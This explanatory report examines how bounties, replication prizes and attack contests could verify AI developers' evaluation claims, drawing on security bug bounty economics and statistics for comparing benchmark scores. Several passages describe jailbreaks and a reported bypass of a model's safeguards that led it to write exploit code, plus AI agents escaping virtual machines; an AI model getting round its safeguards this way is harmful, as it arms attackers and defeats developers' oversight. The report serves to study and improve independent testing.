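# Paying Outsiders to Check AI Developers' Evaluation Claims

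## What a developer claims, and what it takes to check it

AI developers publish claims about their models, such as how a model scores on a mathematics test, whether it could help somebody break into a computer network, or how often it violates its own rules. These evaluation claims appear in launch announcements and in model cards, which list a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Customers and governments act on the claims but usually have too little information to check them. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) describes benchmark scores for the most capable models as mostly self-reported, with independent checks arriving weeks or months after release. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Eight of the reports included a third-party evaluation.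 Several groups have tried to encourage independent checks by paying outsiders who refute a claim, repeat a result or break a safeguard.

In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that its new model Claude Mythos Preview had found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", including some in every major operating system and web browser. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's own developers do not yet know about. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the number, because software maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues withheld those details in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) and conceded that this made some of the claims "difficult to verify".

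Anthropic offered two partial substitutes. Contractors it hired reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The estimate of thousands of severe flaws is extrapolated from that sample. Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from documents it was withholding. When it releases a document, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed since, but this doesn't show that the flaw is real.

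By 2 November 2026, much more was open to inspection. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 629. Outside security firms, again engaged by Anthropic, had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them valid. That rate includes real bugs that others had already reported, and the totals combine findings from several Claude models, so they don't show how many Mythos Preview found. The patches are probably the best evidence, because maintainers had to be convinced that the flaws were real, but they arrive late.

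Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June and could confirm about half of what Anthropic had said. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a known flaw. Whether the model was much better at finding flaws remained unclear, because Anthropic had put up to $100 million of model usage into the search, and earlier models might have found as many on the same budget. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the model itself and found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. A cash reward offered in April for refuting the headline number would have gone unclaimed even if the number was wrong, because the public had neither the model nor the list.

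### What would refute each kind of claim

A replication is an independent attempt to obtain the same result with the same or a closely matching method. A refutation is evidence that shows a claim, as worded, is false. A failed replication often does not refute the claim, because the outsider may have used a different set-up, tried less hard or had an unlucky run.

One genuine success is enough to show that a model *can* do something, and an outsider's failure doesn't disprove it. According to Epoch AI, the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one low-severity flaw and four false positives from Mythos Preview, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it beat earlier tools. This is evidence against a general claim of superiority, but the model could still have found thousands of flaws in other code. A critic of a "can" claim has to challenge the demonstration itself,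 for example by arguing that a person did the hard part or that the model remembered the answer from its training data. Anthropic tested on unknown flaws partly to rule out memorization.

A single verified success refutes the claim that a model cannot do something, but no number of failures proves it. Developers base such claims on failed attempts, so the strength of the evidence depends on how good the attempts were. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. It includes better prompts, more tries, extra training on relevant material (fine-tuning) and the choice of scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, by up to 11 percentage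 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. A tester with a poor scaffold could therefore honestly report that a model fails at a task it can do with a better one.

A tester in a hurry could also miss a capability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators of two Claude models had about a week. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days in most cases. With three weeks or less, they argue, evaluators usually lack the time to build new tests or rerun failed ones. A careful claim that a model "cannot" do something means that it did not do it with the tools and time the testers had. Anyone offering a reward for refuting such a claim has to decide whether challengers may use better tools.

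Claims about how often a model misbehaves are statistical, so a single bad example can't refute them. Suppose a developer states that its model breaks a certain rule in 1% of conversations, and an outsider runs 1,000 conversations and counts 20 breaches. If the true rate were 1%, the expected count would be 10, with a standard deviation of about 3, so a count of 20 would be unlikely. But the result refutes the claim only if the outsider's conversations resemble the ones the developer had in mind and the count is right. Testers often use another AI model to do the counting. If that judge wrongly flagged 1% of compliant conversations, it would add about 10 false breaches, enough to explain the whole discrepancy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Feng and colleagues (2026), who worked out how to calibrate an imperfect AI judge for claims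 that a failure rate lies below some tolerance.

Developers also make claims about their safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works across a whole set of forbidden questions. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. The company said that an external bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak, the trade publication SecurityWeek reported. That result does not rule out that one exists, and Anthropic acknowledged that the UK institute had made early progress toward one, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*.

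The June sentence would have remained true even if somebody had found a universal jailbreak in July. To refute it, a critic would have to show that a participant succeeded within those hours, or that the hours were never worked, and Anthropic holds the records for both. Most readers want to know how hard such a jailbreak is to find. They can't learn much about that from a count of hours unless they also know who spent them and what those people stood to win.

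Even when outsiders find a specific flaw, they and the developer can disagree about what to call it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon found another way around the safeguards, and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. The US government placed export controls on the model after learning of their report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass was minor because weaker models could do the same things, and said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

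Anthropic may well be right about that. But it both made the claim and decided what counted against it, and it admits in the same post that the industry has no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. It proposes four criteria: how much capability an attacker gains, across how many tasks, how easily the jailbreak turns into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. Anthropic also makes a new claim in the post, that a retrained filter stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but outsiders cannot test that figure without knowing the technique.

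### When a gap between two scores means something

Anyone with the questions and the model can rerun a benchmark, but the score also depends on the set-up. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes choices at every stage that can shift the result, from the wording of the prompt to the company that hosts the model. Developers make these choices differently. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that OpenAI for a time ran SWE-bench Verified on 477 of the tasks, while Google seems to have used all of them. OpenAI averaged over four trials for one model, and Google averaged over ten for another.

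Published results often omit the settings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 213 published results for GPT-5 and found that 202 left out the temperature, which controls the randomness of answers, or the limit on answer length. Outside organisations produced 186 of the 213, so most of the omissions were theirs, not OpenAI's. On the mathematics test MATH-500, three organisations reported scores between 84.7% and 98.9% for the same model.

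Suppose, though, that the set-ups match. A developer reports 70% on 500 questions, and an outsider runs the test and gets 66%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic for deciding whether the gap means anything. Think of the 500 questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. A score of *p* on *n* questions, each marked right or wrong, then has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which measures how far the score would typically stray if somebody drew new questions and ran the test again. For the developer this comes to 2.05 points and for the outsider to 2.12. For two independent runs, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares:

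√(2.05² + 2.12²) ≈ 2.9 points

The gap of 4 points is about 1.4 standard errors. By the usual convention, a difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, here 5.8 points, to be treated as more than chance. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from roughly −2 to +10 points, so the outsider has not refuted the developer's claim. With the same two percentages, each run would need more than 1,000 questions for the gap to exceed 1.96 standard errors.

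The outsider can get a more precise result from the same 500 questions by comparing the runs question by question. Hard questions tend to be hard in both runs, so much of the noise cancels. Suppose the totals are still 350 and 330 correct answers, but the runs disagree on only 50 questions, with only the developer's run correct on 35 of them and only the outsider's correct on the other 15. The standard error of the difference, computed from the 500 individual differences, then drops to 1.4 points, which makes the 4-point gap almost three standard errors wide. That would be a real discrepancy in need of an explanation. If the runs instead disagree on 220 questions, pairing doesn't help, and the standard error stays near 2.9 points.

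Averaging several answers to each question helps further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that when two models take the same test, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, and this randomness averages out over repeated answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a convincing gap between two models is 11 points in an unpaired comparison, but only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. This analysis requires the developer's result on every question, not just a single percentage in a launch post.

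Some tests have the opposite problem and find discrepancies too easily. Epoch AI has compared developers' reported scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own runs, treating its own score as the true value and its own standard error of 2 to 3 points as the only noise. But a developer's run is noisy too. If it were independent and equally noisy, a test designed to raise a false alarm one time in 20 would raise one about one time in six. Standard errors can also be too small. Questions about the same passage of text are not independent, and Miller found that on one reading test the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if they were. Messing (2026), also cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, estimates that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

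Anyone who offers a reward for refuting a score has to fix the test settings, the number of runs, and how far the challenger's result must differ from the claimed score to win before anyone starts. Otherwise, a challenger could rerun a noisy test until it gave a low score.

### What a tester needs to be able to see

Testers differ in how much of a model they can reach, and this limits which claims they can test.

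| Access | What it adds | Claims it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Ordinary use, with safeguards on | Safeguard claims that one working jailbreak would refute; "cannot" claims, if the tester succeeds |
| Programming interface | Thousands of automated queries and control of some settings | Benchmark scores and misbehaviour rates |
| Model without safeguards | Answers from a version that does not refuse, with filters off | "Cannot" claims, since a failure no longer looks the same as a refusal |
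| Weights | Fine-tuning and inspection of the model's internal activity | "Cannot" claims under much stronger elicitation; hidden behaviour that ordinary queries miss |
| Internal records | Logs, full test reports and unpublished runs | Whether a search took place as described, and whether the developer left out bad results |

A tester with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the model's weights, internal workings or logs. Charnock and colleagues also count access to a model without safeguards as black-box, as long as the tester sees only its outputs. They use "grey-box" for partial access between black-box and full "white-box" access, such as seeing the probabilities behind each word or being able to fine-tune the model on one's own data. The main benefit of deeper access is that tests miss fewer dangerous abilities. It also raises the risk of leaks, since a tester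 might reconstruct parts of the model or leave with a list of weaknesses in its filters.

If a developer claims that its model cannot do something, a member of the public can sometimes refute the claim with a single success through the public product, which is as conclusive as a success with access to the full weights. A failed attempt by the same person is very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. A replication also needs the same model, and developers replace models often. Epoch AI found that part of the confusion over Mythos Preview arose because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version than others.

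Public testing is not enough to check the claim in the last row of the table. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that most third-party assessments use public information and products, which rarely reveal the exact test conditions or whether a developer softened or withheld a bad finding. They propose giving auditors confidential access.

### Paying for the check

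A funder can pay outsiders to check a claim in four ways, each suited to a different kind of claim. A bounty is a payment promised in advance to anyone who delivers a specified finding. It suits claims that a single counterexample can disprove, such as "the model cannot do X". A replication prize pays people to repeat a published result. It suits scores and rates, which a careful rerun can check. An attack contest invites many outsiders to break a system within a set period, and is the natural way to test safeguards. In a replication market, people trade contracts that pay out according to whether a result replicates, so the price serves as a forecast. Someone still has to run at least some of the replications to settle the contracts, but the prices may help decide which ones are worth running.

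The proposal to use bounties for claims about AI goes back at least to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., April 2020), a report by 59 authors from universities, companies and research institutes. They complained that ethics principles were vague and that outsiders could not tell whether developers kept to them. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can make more or less likely. Software companies already paid outsiders to report security flaws, and the report proposed that AI developers pilot similar "bias and safety bounties" so that outsiders would verify or refute more claims. It also suggested tying the bounties to a model's documentation, with rewards for reporting problematic behaviour that the documentation had missed.

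The 2020 paper acknowledged that bounties could not establish that a system is safe, and that finding no problems might mean little, because too few people might be able to hunt for them. It also warned that badly specified rewards could draw talent into useless work. It noted that the analogy with software was imperfect, because developers often have no ready fix for a flaw in a model. But it argued that a developer might still pay for the information, since accurate documentation is useful in itself. Similarly, refuting a developer's claim is useful even if nobody can repair the model.

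OpenAI ran an early trial in 2022, the ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which asked users for examples of problematic output. It received 1,500 entries and gave 20 prizes of $500 each in credits for its own services. *AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examined the result. One researcher thought no entry had taught OpenAI's staff anything important, though some added examples of known problems, and attributed this mainly to mistakes in the contest's design.

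How a programme of this kind works depends on who pays, who judges, who may take part, and what the organisers publish. In this contest, OpenAI paid, an internal OpenAI panel judged, and ChatGPT users entered. OpenAI did not release the entries, and outsiders could not use the contest to check anything.

Rethink Priorities compared three designs for paying outsiders to test AI models. In the one it prefers, an independent organisation or a government defines dangerous capabilities in advance and pays members of the public up to $1 million per prize for eliciting them from models already on the market. The other two designs leave more to the developer. In one, a panel convened by the developer judges public entries against broad criteria and pays up to $10,000. In the other, invited testers get extra access to a private system, possibly before release, and are paid up to $100,000. The organisers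 of both public designs would by default publish the entries they considered safe to publish, while the invited testers' findings might stay secret. An organiser working without the developer's consent would have to look into the legal risks. A safe harbor, which is a developer's promise not to ban or sue good-faith testers, would reduce those risks.

The report's author recommends trials costing $50,000 to $500,000 each but doubts that bounties will remain a good idea as models improve. Bounties may lead strangers to produce dangerous behaviour in models, and may spread the knowledge of how to do so. The report likens the worst cases to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. It recommends reviewing the risks annually and ending public bounties if models become too dangerous for them. The concern applies most to the favoured design,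 because a winning entry shows that a model on public sale can do something its developer's testers had not found.

If a developer requires participants to keep their findings private, a bounty may pay people to withhold findings they would otherwise have published.

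## Security bug bounties: what a price on flaws can and cannot show

Software companies have paid outsiders to find flaws in their products for much longer than AI developers have. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its web browser in 1995, and many large technology companies now run permanent bounty programmes. Researchers have had time to study how testers respond to rewards and to ask whether an unclaimed reward is evidence that a product is secure.

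### From report to payment

A company that starts a bug bounty first publishes its scope, which covers the products outsiders may attack and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. In August 2026, the cloud company Vercel offered up to $1 million in total to people who could break out of its Sandbox product, which runs untrusted code, including code from AI agents (Vercel, 2026). Sandbox runs this code inside a small virtual machine, a simulated computer that should keep the code away from the physical machine underneath (the host) and from other customers. Under its scope, Vercel would pay for an escape to the host, an attack on another customer's sandbox, or a way past the firewall that limits network connections. It excluded escapes that stopped at an inner layer, the container, because it did not count that layer as a security boundary.

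Testers look for flaws and send in reports, usually through a platform such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne. A report normally includes a proof of concept, which is a working demonstration that the flaw does what the tester says. Vercel, which used HackerOne, required a live demonstration and would not pay for flaws that a tester had only inferred by analysing code.

Staff then triage the report by reproducing the finding, checking that it is within the program's scope and grading its severity, which determines the payment. Vercel's scale ran from $1,000 for the least serious flaws to $50,000 for those that let an attacker read or change another customer's data.

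Triage staff also have to decide whether a flaw is new, since most programmes pay only the first person to report it. Vercel tied each bounty to a single root cause and listed the classes of flaw it would treat as duplicates. Sometimes only part of a finding is new. At Pwn2Own Berlin, a three-day hacking contest in May 2026, Sina Kheirkhah broke into Red Hat Linux with two flaws, one of them already known. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists the entry as both a success and a "collision", and Kheirkhah still earned $7,000.

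The last step is disclosure, when a company that has a fix may credit the finder and publish the details. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Vercel promised to publish an account whatever the outcome. OpenAI's policy is to add flaws that outsiders report in its products to the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws (OpenAI, 2025). If a company skips disclosure, the bounty may improve the product, but outsiders learn nothing they could use to judge the product.

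### The reward as a measure of security

Schechter (2002), in *How to Buy Better Testing*, proposed using the reward to measure what it costs to find a flaw. A company offers a small sum for a new flaw and raises it until somebody delivers one. It then pays, fixes the flaw and starts again. If an offer of $20,000 has stood for months without a taker, the next flaw probably costs more than that to find. Anyone who does claim the money presumably expected to spend less. Customers could then compare two products by the price at which flaws turn up, which would be more useful to most of them than comparing lists of security features.

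In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) argued that this scheme is best understood as an auction with one buyer and many possible sellers. A tester who finds a flaw while the reward is low has a reason to wait for it to rise. The main reason not to wait is that a rival may report the flaw first. The price is therefore informative only if several people can find the flaw. If only one person has the necessary skill, or the capable testers agree to hold out, the reward can climb far above what the search cost.

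*A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Böhme, 2006) compares rewards of this kind with three other market arrangements. Vulnerability brokers, such as the Zero Day Initiative, which runs Pwn2Own, buy flaws from the people who find them. Exploit derivatives are contracts that pay out if a flaw in a product comes to light by a certain date, much like those in a replication market. In cyber-insurance, the premium reflects how risky the insurer thinks a customer's systems are. Böhme's criteria included how much information each arrangement produces and the incentives it creates. Brokers produce little public information because they usually keep their prices private. A standing reward is public, but it gives only a lower bound on the cost of finding a flaw, and that bound changes only when the company changes the offer or somebody claims it. The price of a derivative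 can change whenever traders learn something new.

All of these prices depend on the tools testers have at the time. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run in which its AI agents confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million in model usage. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, put the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw and noted that OpenAI had not released the model. That figure is an average that excludes the cost of building the model, whereas Schechter's price is the cost of finding the next flaw. Even so, a reward of several thousand dollars that went unclaimed a year earlier would be poor evidence of how hard Linux is to break now. The code may be no worse, but searching it has become much cheaper for anyone with such a model.

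### When searching pays

A reward measures the cost of finding flaws only if people look for them, and a tester has to decide whether to look before knowing what is there. Let *R* be the reward and *p* the tester's chance of being the first to report a valid flaw. Let *h* be the hours that the search takes and *w* the value of an hour of the tester's time. Searching pays when

*pR* > *hw*

and the lowest reward that makes it worthwhile is *hw*/*p*.

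Suppose the reward is $10,000 and a thorough search takes 60 hours. The tester could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, so the search costs $6,000. If the tester has a 70% chance of finding a flaw and nobody else is looking, the expected reward is $7,000, which is $1,000 more than the search costs.

Now suppose that other testers with the same skills are after the same flaw, and that only the first to report it gets paid. If each of *n* testers independently has a chance *q* of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. By symmetry, each has an equal share of that chance of being first:

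*p* = (1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*) / *n*

With *q* at 70%, the numbers come out as follows.

| Testers searching | Chance that somebody finds the flaw | Each tester's chance of being first | Each tester's expected reward | Reward needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | $7,000 | $8,600 |
| 2 | 91% | 45.5% | $4,550 | $13,200 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 20% | $2,000 | $30,100 |

A second tester makes the company more likely to hear about the flaw, but both testers now lose money on average. A tester who expects a rival will therefore not try for the $10,000 reward. If every capable tester does the same, nobody claims the reward, even though any one of them would probably have found the flaw.

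Competition among testers also makes the reward a misleading measure of security. For five testers to take part, the reward must roughly cover the cost of all five searches. An attacker who wants to use the flaw doesn't need to find it first, so they can ignore most of this competition. A company that had to offer $30,000 before anyone delivered might conclude that its product was expensive to break, even though a single attacker could have spent $6,000 on a search with a 70% chance of finding the same flaw.

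Distrust of the adjudicator, the person or panel that decides whether a report earns the reward, has a similar effect. If the lone tester in the first row expects the company to reject one valid report in five, the expected reward falls from $7,000 to $5,600, which is less than the search costs.

In practice, most people who enter bounty programmes earn very little. In 2025, the security company Sophos offered rewards of up to $80,000, and about 420 researchers took part. It paid $59,400 for about 52 reports, an average of around $1,140 per paid report. The average per participant was about $140, less than an hour and a half's pay at the rate in the example. Many participants probably spent little time on it. Others may have worked for practice, reputation or enjoyment, which lowers the effective value of *w*, so some flaws are reported for less than it cost to find them.

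### What the records of real programmes show

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of payments for flaws in two web browsers. Google had paid roughly $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla roughly $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox. The flaws they paid for made up 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Each programme cost about as much as employing one more member of the browser's security team, and one employee would be unlikely to find a quarter of the flaws.

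The average rewards, about $1,160 per flaw in Chrome and $3,000 in Firefox, do not show that Firefox was more than twice as hard to break. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 for nearly every flaw, so its average reflects company policy rather than the cost of searching. Google paid less for ordinary flaws and much more for a few exceptional ones. To get the kind of measurement Schechter wanted, both companies would have had to start with a low reward and raise it until reports arrived.

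Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* As a tester keeps working on the same product, the chance of finding another flaw falls faster than the rewards rise to compensate. Testers therefore have a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where the easy flaws have not yet been found. Companies want to attract as many testers as possible, because a newcomer with different skills may find flaws the regulars have missed, but having more testers also increases competition for each reward.

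When reports to an older programme dwindle, the product may have become more secure, or the testers may have left for more profitable work. An outsider who sees only the number of reports cannot tell which happened. Data on how many people were still searching, and for how long, would help, but companies seldom publish it.

In *Hacking for Good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne data to estimate how the number of valid reports responds to the reward. They found an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median, which means a 10% increase in the reward brings 1% to 2% more valid reports. By that estimate, a company that doubled its rewards would receive only 7% to 15% more. They also found that programmes receive fewer valid reports as they age, and that a company's revenue and fame have little effect on the number it receives.

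This makes it harder to infer a product's security from the price offered for its flaws. If raising rewards barely increases the number of reports, a company that goes from $10,000 to $20,000 and gets no new reports has learned little, because it would probably have got few even if the product were full of flaws. But the estimate comes from ordinary programmes and ordinary changes in reward. A sum large enough to let a team drop its other work for a month might have a much bigger effect.

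### Schneier's objection and Vercel's million dollars

Companies also run short, heavily publicised contests and sometimes cite an unclaimed prize as evidence of security. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier criticised this practice in a 1998 essay, *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, arguing that the rules are often unfair, for instance because contestants get less information than a real attacker would have. He also argued that nobody controls the analysis, so a prize may go unclaimed because no competent person spent time on it, and that prizes are usually too small. At $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize paid for two weeks of an expert's time, which was not enough to read the code properly, and the expert could still lose to somebody faster. Schneier concluded that a product that survives a contest is not obviously more trustworthy than one that never had a contest.

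Vercel's challenge was a better test than the ones Schneier had in mind, because contestants attacked the real product and Vercel explained how it was built. The challenge ran from 18 August to 1 September 2026. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, told The Stack that the challenge would bring "transparency to what frontier models can and cannot do" against real safeguards.

Early evidence suggested that the sandbox was hard to escape. Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had tested it with an open-weight model without safeguards, which did not get out. *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in a separate experiment in September, an AI agent found ways to escape from one common type of virtual machine but could not complete an escape from Firecracker, the type that Vercel uses.

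On 3 October, Rauch confirmed that a contestant had found a serious and previously unknown flaw, as Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reported. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai had found it in Linux itself, in code that most large cloud companies use to keep their customers apart. The Linux maintainers rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). On Vercel's live system, Yibelo showed that code inside a sandbox could read parts of the host's memory. Yibelo gained full control of a host only on their own machines, which had the same set-up as Vercel's. No contestant showed that they had read a customer's files or secrets.

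Antipov reports that Vercel paid Yibelo the full $50,000. The published rules offered that sum for flaws that let an attacker read or change another customer's data, so Vercel seems to have judged the flaw by what it made possible, without requiring anyone to steal real data to prove it. That was sensible, and a generous adjudicator makes the next contest more attractive. But the adjudicator had to use discretion even though the pay scale was detailed and nobody disputed the flaw.

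This outcome refutes the claim that the sandbox's boundary would hold as conclusively as any contest could. It also supports Schneier's objection. Yibelo reports in *PwnEscape* that Vercel's final tally contained just one critical finding, and the team came across the underlying weakness within three days of starting. If pwn.ai had been busy with other work during those two weeks, Vercel could have truthfully announced that it had offered a million dollars and nobody had found a critical flaw, even though the flaw was still in the code.

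The headline figure of $1 million was also much larger than anything a contestant could expect from one discovery. The contest capped the reward for each report at $50,000, so *R* in the tester's calculation was at most $50,000, and the full $1 million could be paid only if there were at least 20 such flaws to find. At Schneier's rate of $125 an hour, $50,000 pays for 400 hours, or ten weeks of work. That is five times what Schneier's example allowed, but other buyers may offer more. When Google launched a bounty programme in 2024 for KVM, the part of Linux on which Firecracker relies, it offered $250,000 for a full escape.

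In an earlier contest, in December 2025, Vercel asked 116 researchers to find ways past the filter that protected its customers from a newly discovered flaw in web software. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) reports that the company paid out more than $1 million and made 20 updates to the filter, or about $50,000 per update. Vercel spent at a similar rate on both occasions, but its testers found many holes in the filter and only one critical flaw in the sandbox. This suggests that the sandbox was harder to break, which is the kind of comparison Schechter hoped for. The comparison is rough, because the two jobs call for different skills and the whole industry was working on the web software flaw during the filter contest.

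Larger contests can leave some targets almost untouched. Pwn2Own Berlin awarded $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws in May 2026, or about $27,600 per flaw, Childs reports. But researchers made attempts on only ten targets, according to Trend Micro's account of the AI products in the contest. The organisers had received a record number of submissions, more than they could admit, and then unexpectedly many contestants withdrew. A product may therefore have come through Pwn2Own unbroken because nobody attacked it.

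A prize can go unclaimed even when the system has a known flaw. In the autumn of 2026, somebody offered a Bitcoin reward for breaking into a server that ran an unpatched version of the programming language PHP, to test claims that AI had made such attacks easy. A hacker broke in and claimed the money, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server*. Before that, the reward was unclaimed, just as it would have been on a secure server.

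### The cost of judging when AI writes the reports

A company that runs a bug bounty has to pay someone to read every report, including the invalid ones. Suppose each report takes two hours to assess, at $100 an hour. If 15% of reports are valid, the company spends about $1,300 on assessment for every real flaw, on top of the reward. If only 5% are valid, it spends $4,000.

AI lowers that share because a language model can write a plausible report in a few minutes. With *h* close to zero, even a tiny chance of payment makes a report worth sending. A 0.5% chance of a $2,000 reward is worth $10, which more than covers five minutes of somebody's time and a few cents of model usage. The sender can repeat this across hundreds of programmes, while each company still needs two hours to find out that the report describes no real flaw.

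The maintainers of curl, the code library in which Claude Mythos Preview later found one minor flaw, had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws since 2019. Their lead, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the share of valid reports had once been above 15% but fell below 5% in 2025. He ended all cash rewards in January 2026. Sophos recalls this in an account of its own programme, where AI had also made the ratio of valid to invalid reports much worse.

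People kept sending reports to curl after it stopped paying for them. By April 2026, Stenberg was describing less junk and many good reports, which took hours each day to handle. The end of the rewards may not be the only reason for the improvement, because AI tools also became much better at finding real flaws during those months. The episode shows that valid reports can keep arriving without payment, which fits Sridhar and Ng's finding that money has a weak effect on them. Filtering out junk solves only part of the problem, because maintainers also have to read the good reports and fix the flaws they describe.

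GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, kept its rewards but made them depend on a tester's record. It had seen submissions rise sharply and thought that AI had made it easier to take part. In July 2026, it split its programme into a public tier with fixed payments and an invitation-only tier.

| Severity | Public tier | Invited testers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
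| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Testers qualify for the higher tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Newcomers without a track record on HackerOne can send up to four reports while they establish one. This limit makes spam much less profitable because senders can no longer rely on volume. But a newcomer who finds a serious flaw earns a quarter of what an invited tester would get for it. Maillart and colleagues' results suggest that newcomers are the people a mature programme most needs. TechRadar's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* presents the change mainly as a response to low-quality reports.

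OpenAI, by contrast, has raised its rewards for everybody. When it launched its security bounty in April 2023, it announced payments from $200 to $20,000. In 2025 it raised the maximum to $100,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. In November 2026 it raised its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws, more than quadrupling their midpoints on average. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000, and that an exceptional one can still earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses.

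The bonuses go to high-quality reports and to testers who have risen through a five-level loyalty scheme, so OpenAI, like GitHub, pays more to people with a good record. Sridhar and Ng estimate that quadrupling a reward would bring only 15% to 32% more valid reports, but OpenAI may care more about which reports it gets than how many. OpenAI announced the same week that its engineers already use the company's own models to find and reproduce flaws, and that an outside firm, Cathedral, is joining its staff for the next round of internal testing. The flaws that remain after this work are probably the hardest for outsiders to find.

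### Where the analogy with AI models breaks

When OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with the behaviour of its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported that OpenAI excluded them because they are not discrete bugs that a developer can fix directly. OpenAI (2026) has since opened a separate bounty for safety problems that are not security flaws, but the difficulty remains and affects several steps of the bounty process.

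Triage depends on reproducing the flaw. A good software exploit works nearly every time, which is why Vercel could insist on a live demonstration. A language model's output is partly random, so the same input may produce a forbidden answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next. Suppose an input produces the forbidden answer in 2% of attempts and the triage staff try it 50 times. The chance that they never see the forbidden answer is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so they would reject more than a third of honest reports of this kind. They would need 149 attempts to bring that risk below 5%. The rules of a bounty for AI models therefore have to specify both what counts as a failure and how often it must occur.

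Fixes are also less certain for AI models than for software. A programmer can point to the line that was wrong and show that the old attack no longer works, although software patches are not always complete. The programmer who wrote the Linux patch for Yibelo's flaw described it as "a defence in depth measure", with a fuller check still to come. A developer who retrains a model against a reported failure usually makes the failure rarer. To show with 95% confidence that it now happens less than once in 1,000 attempts, the developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and the result would apply only to inputs like those tested.

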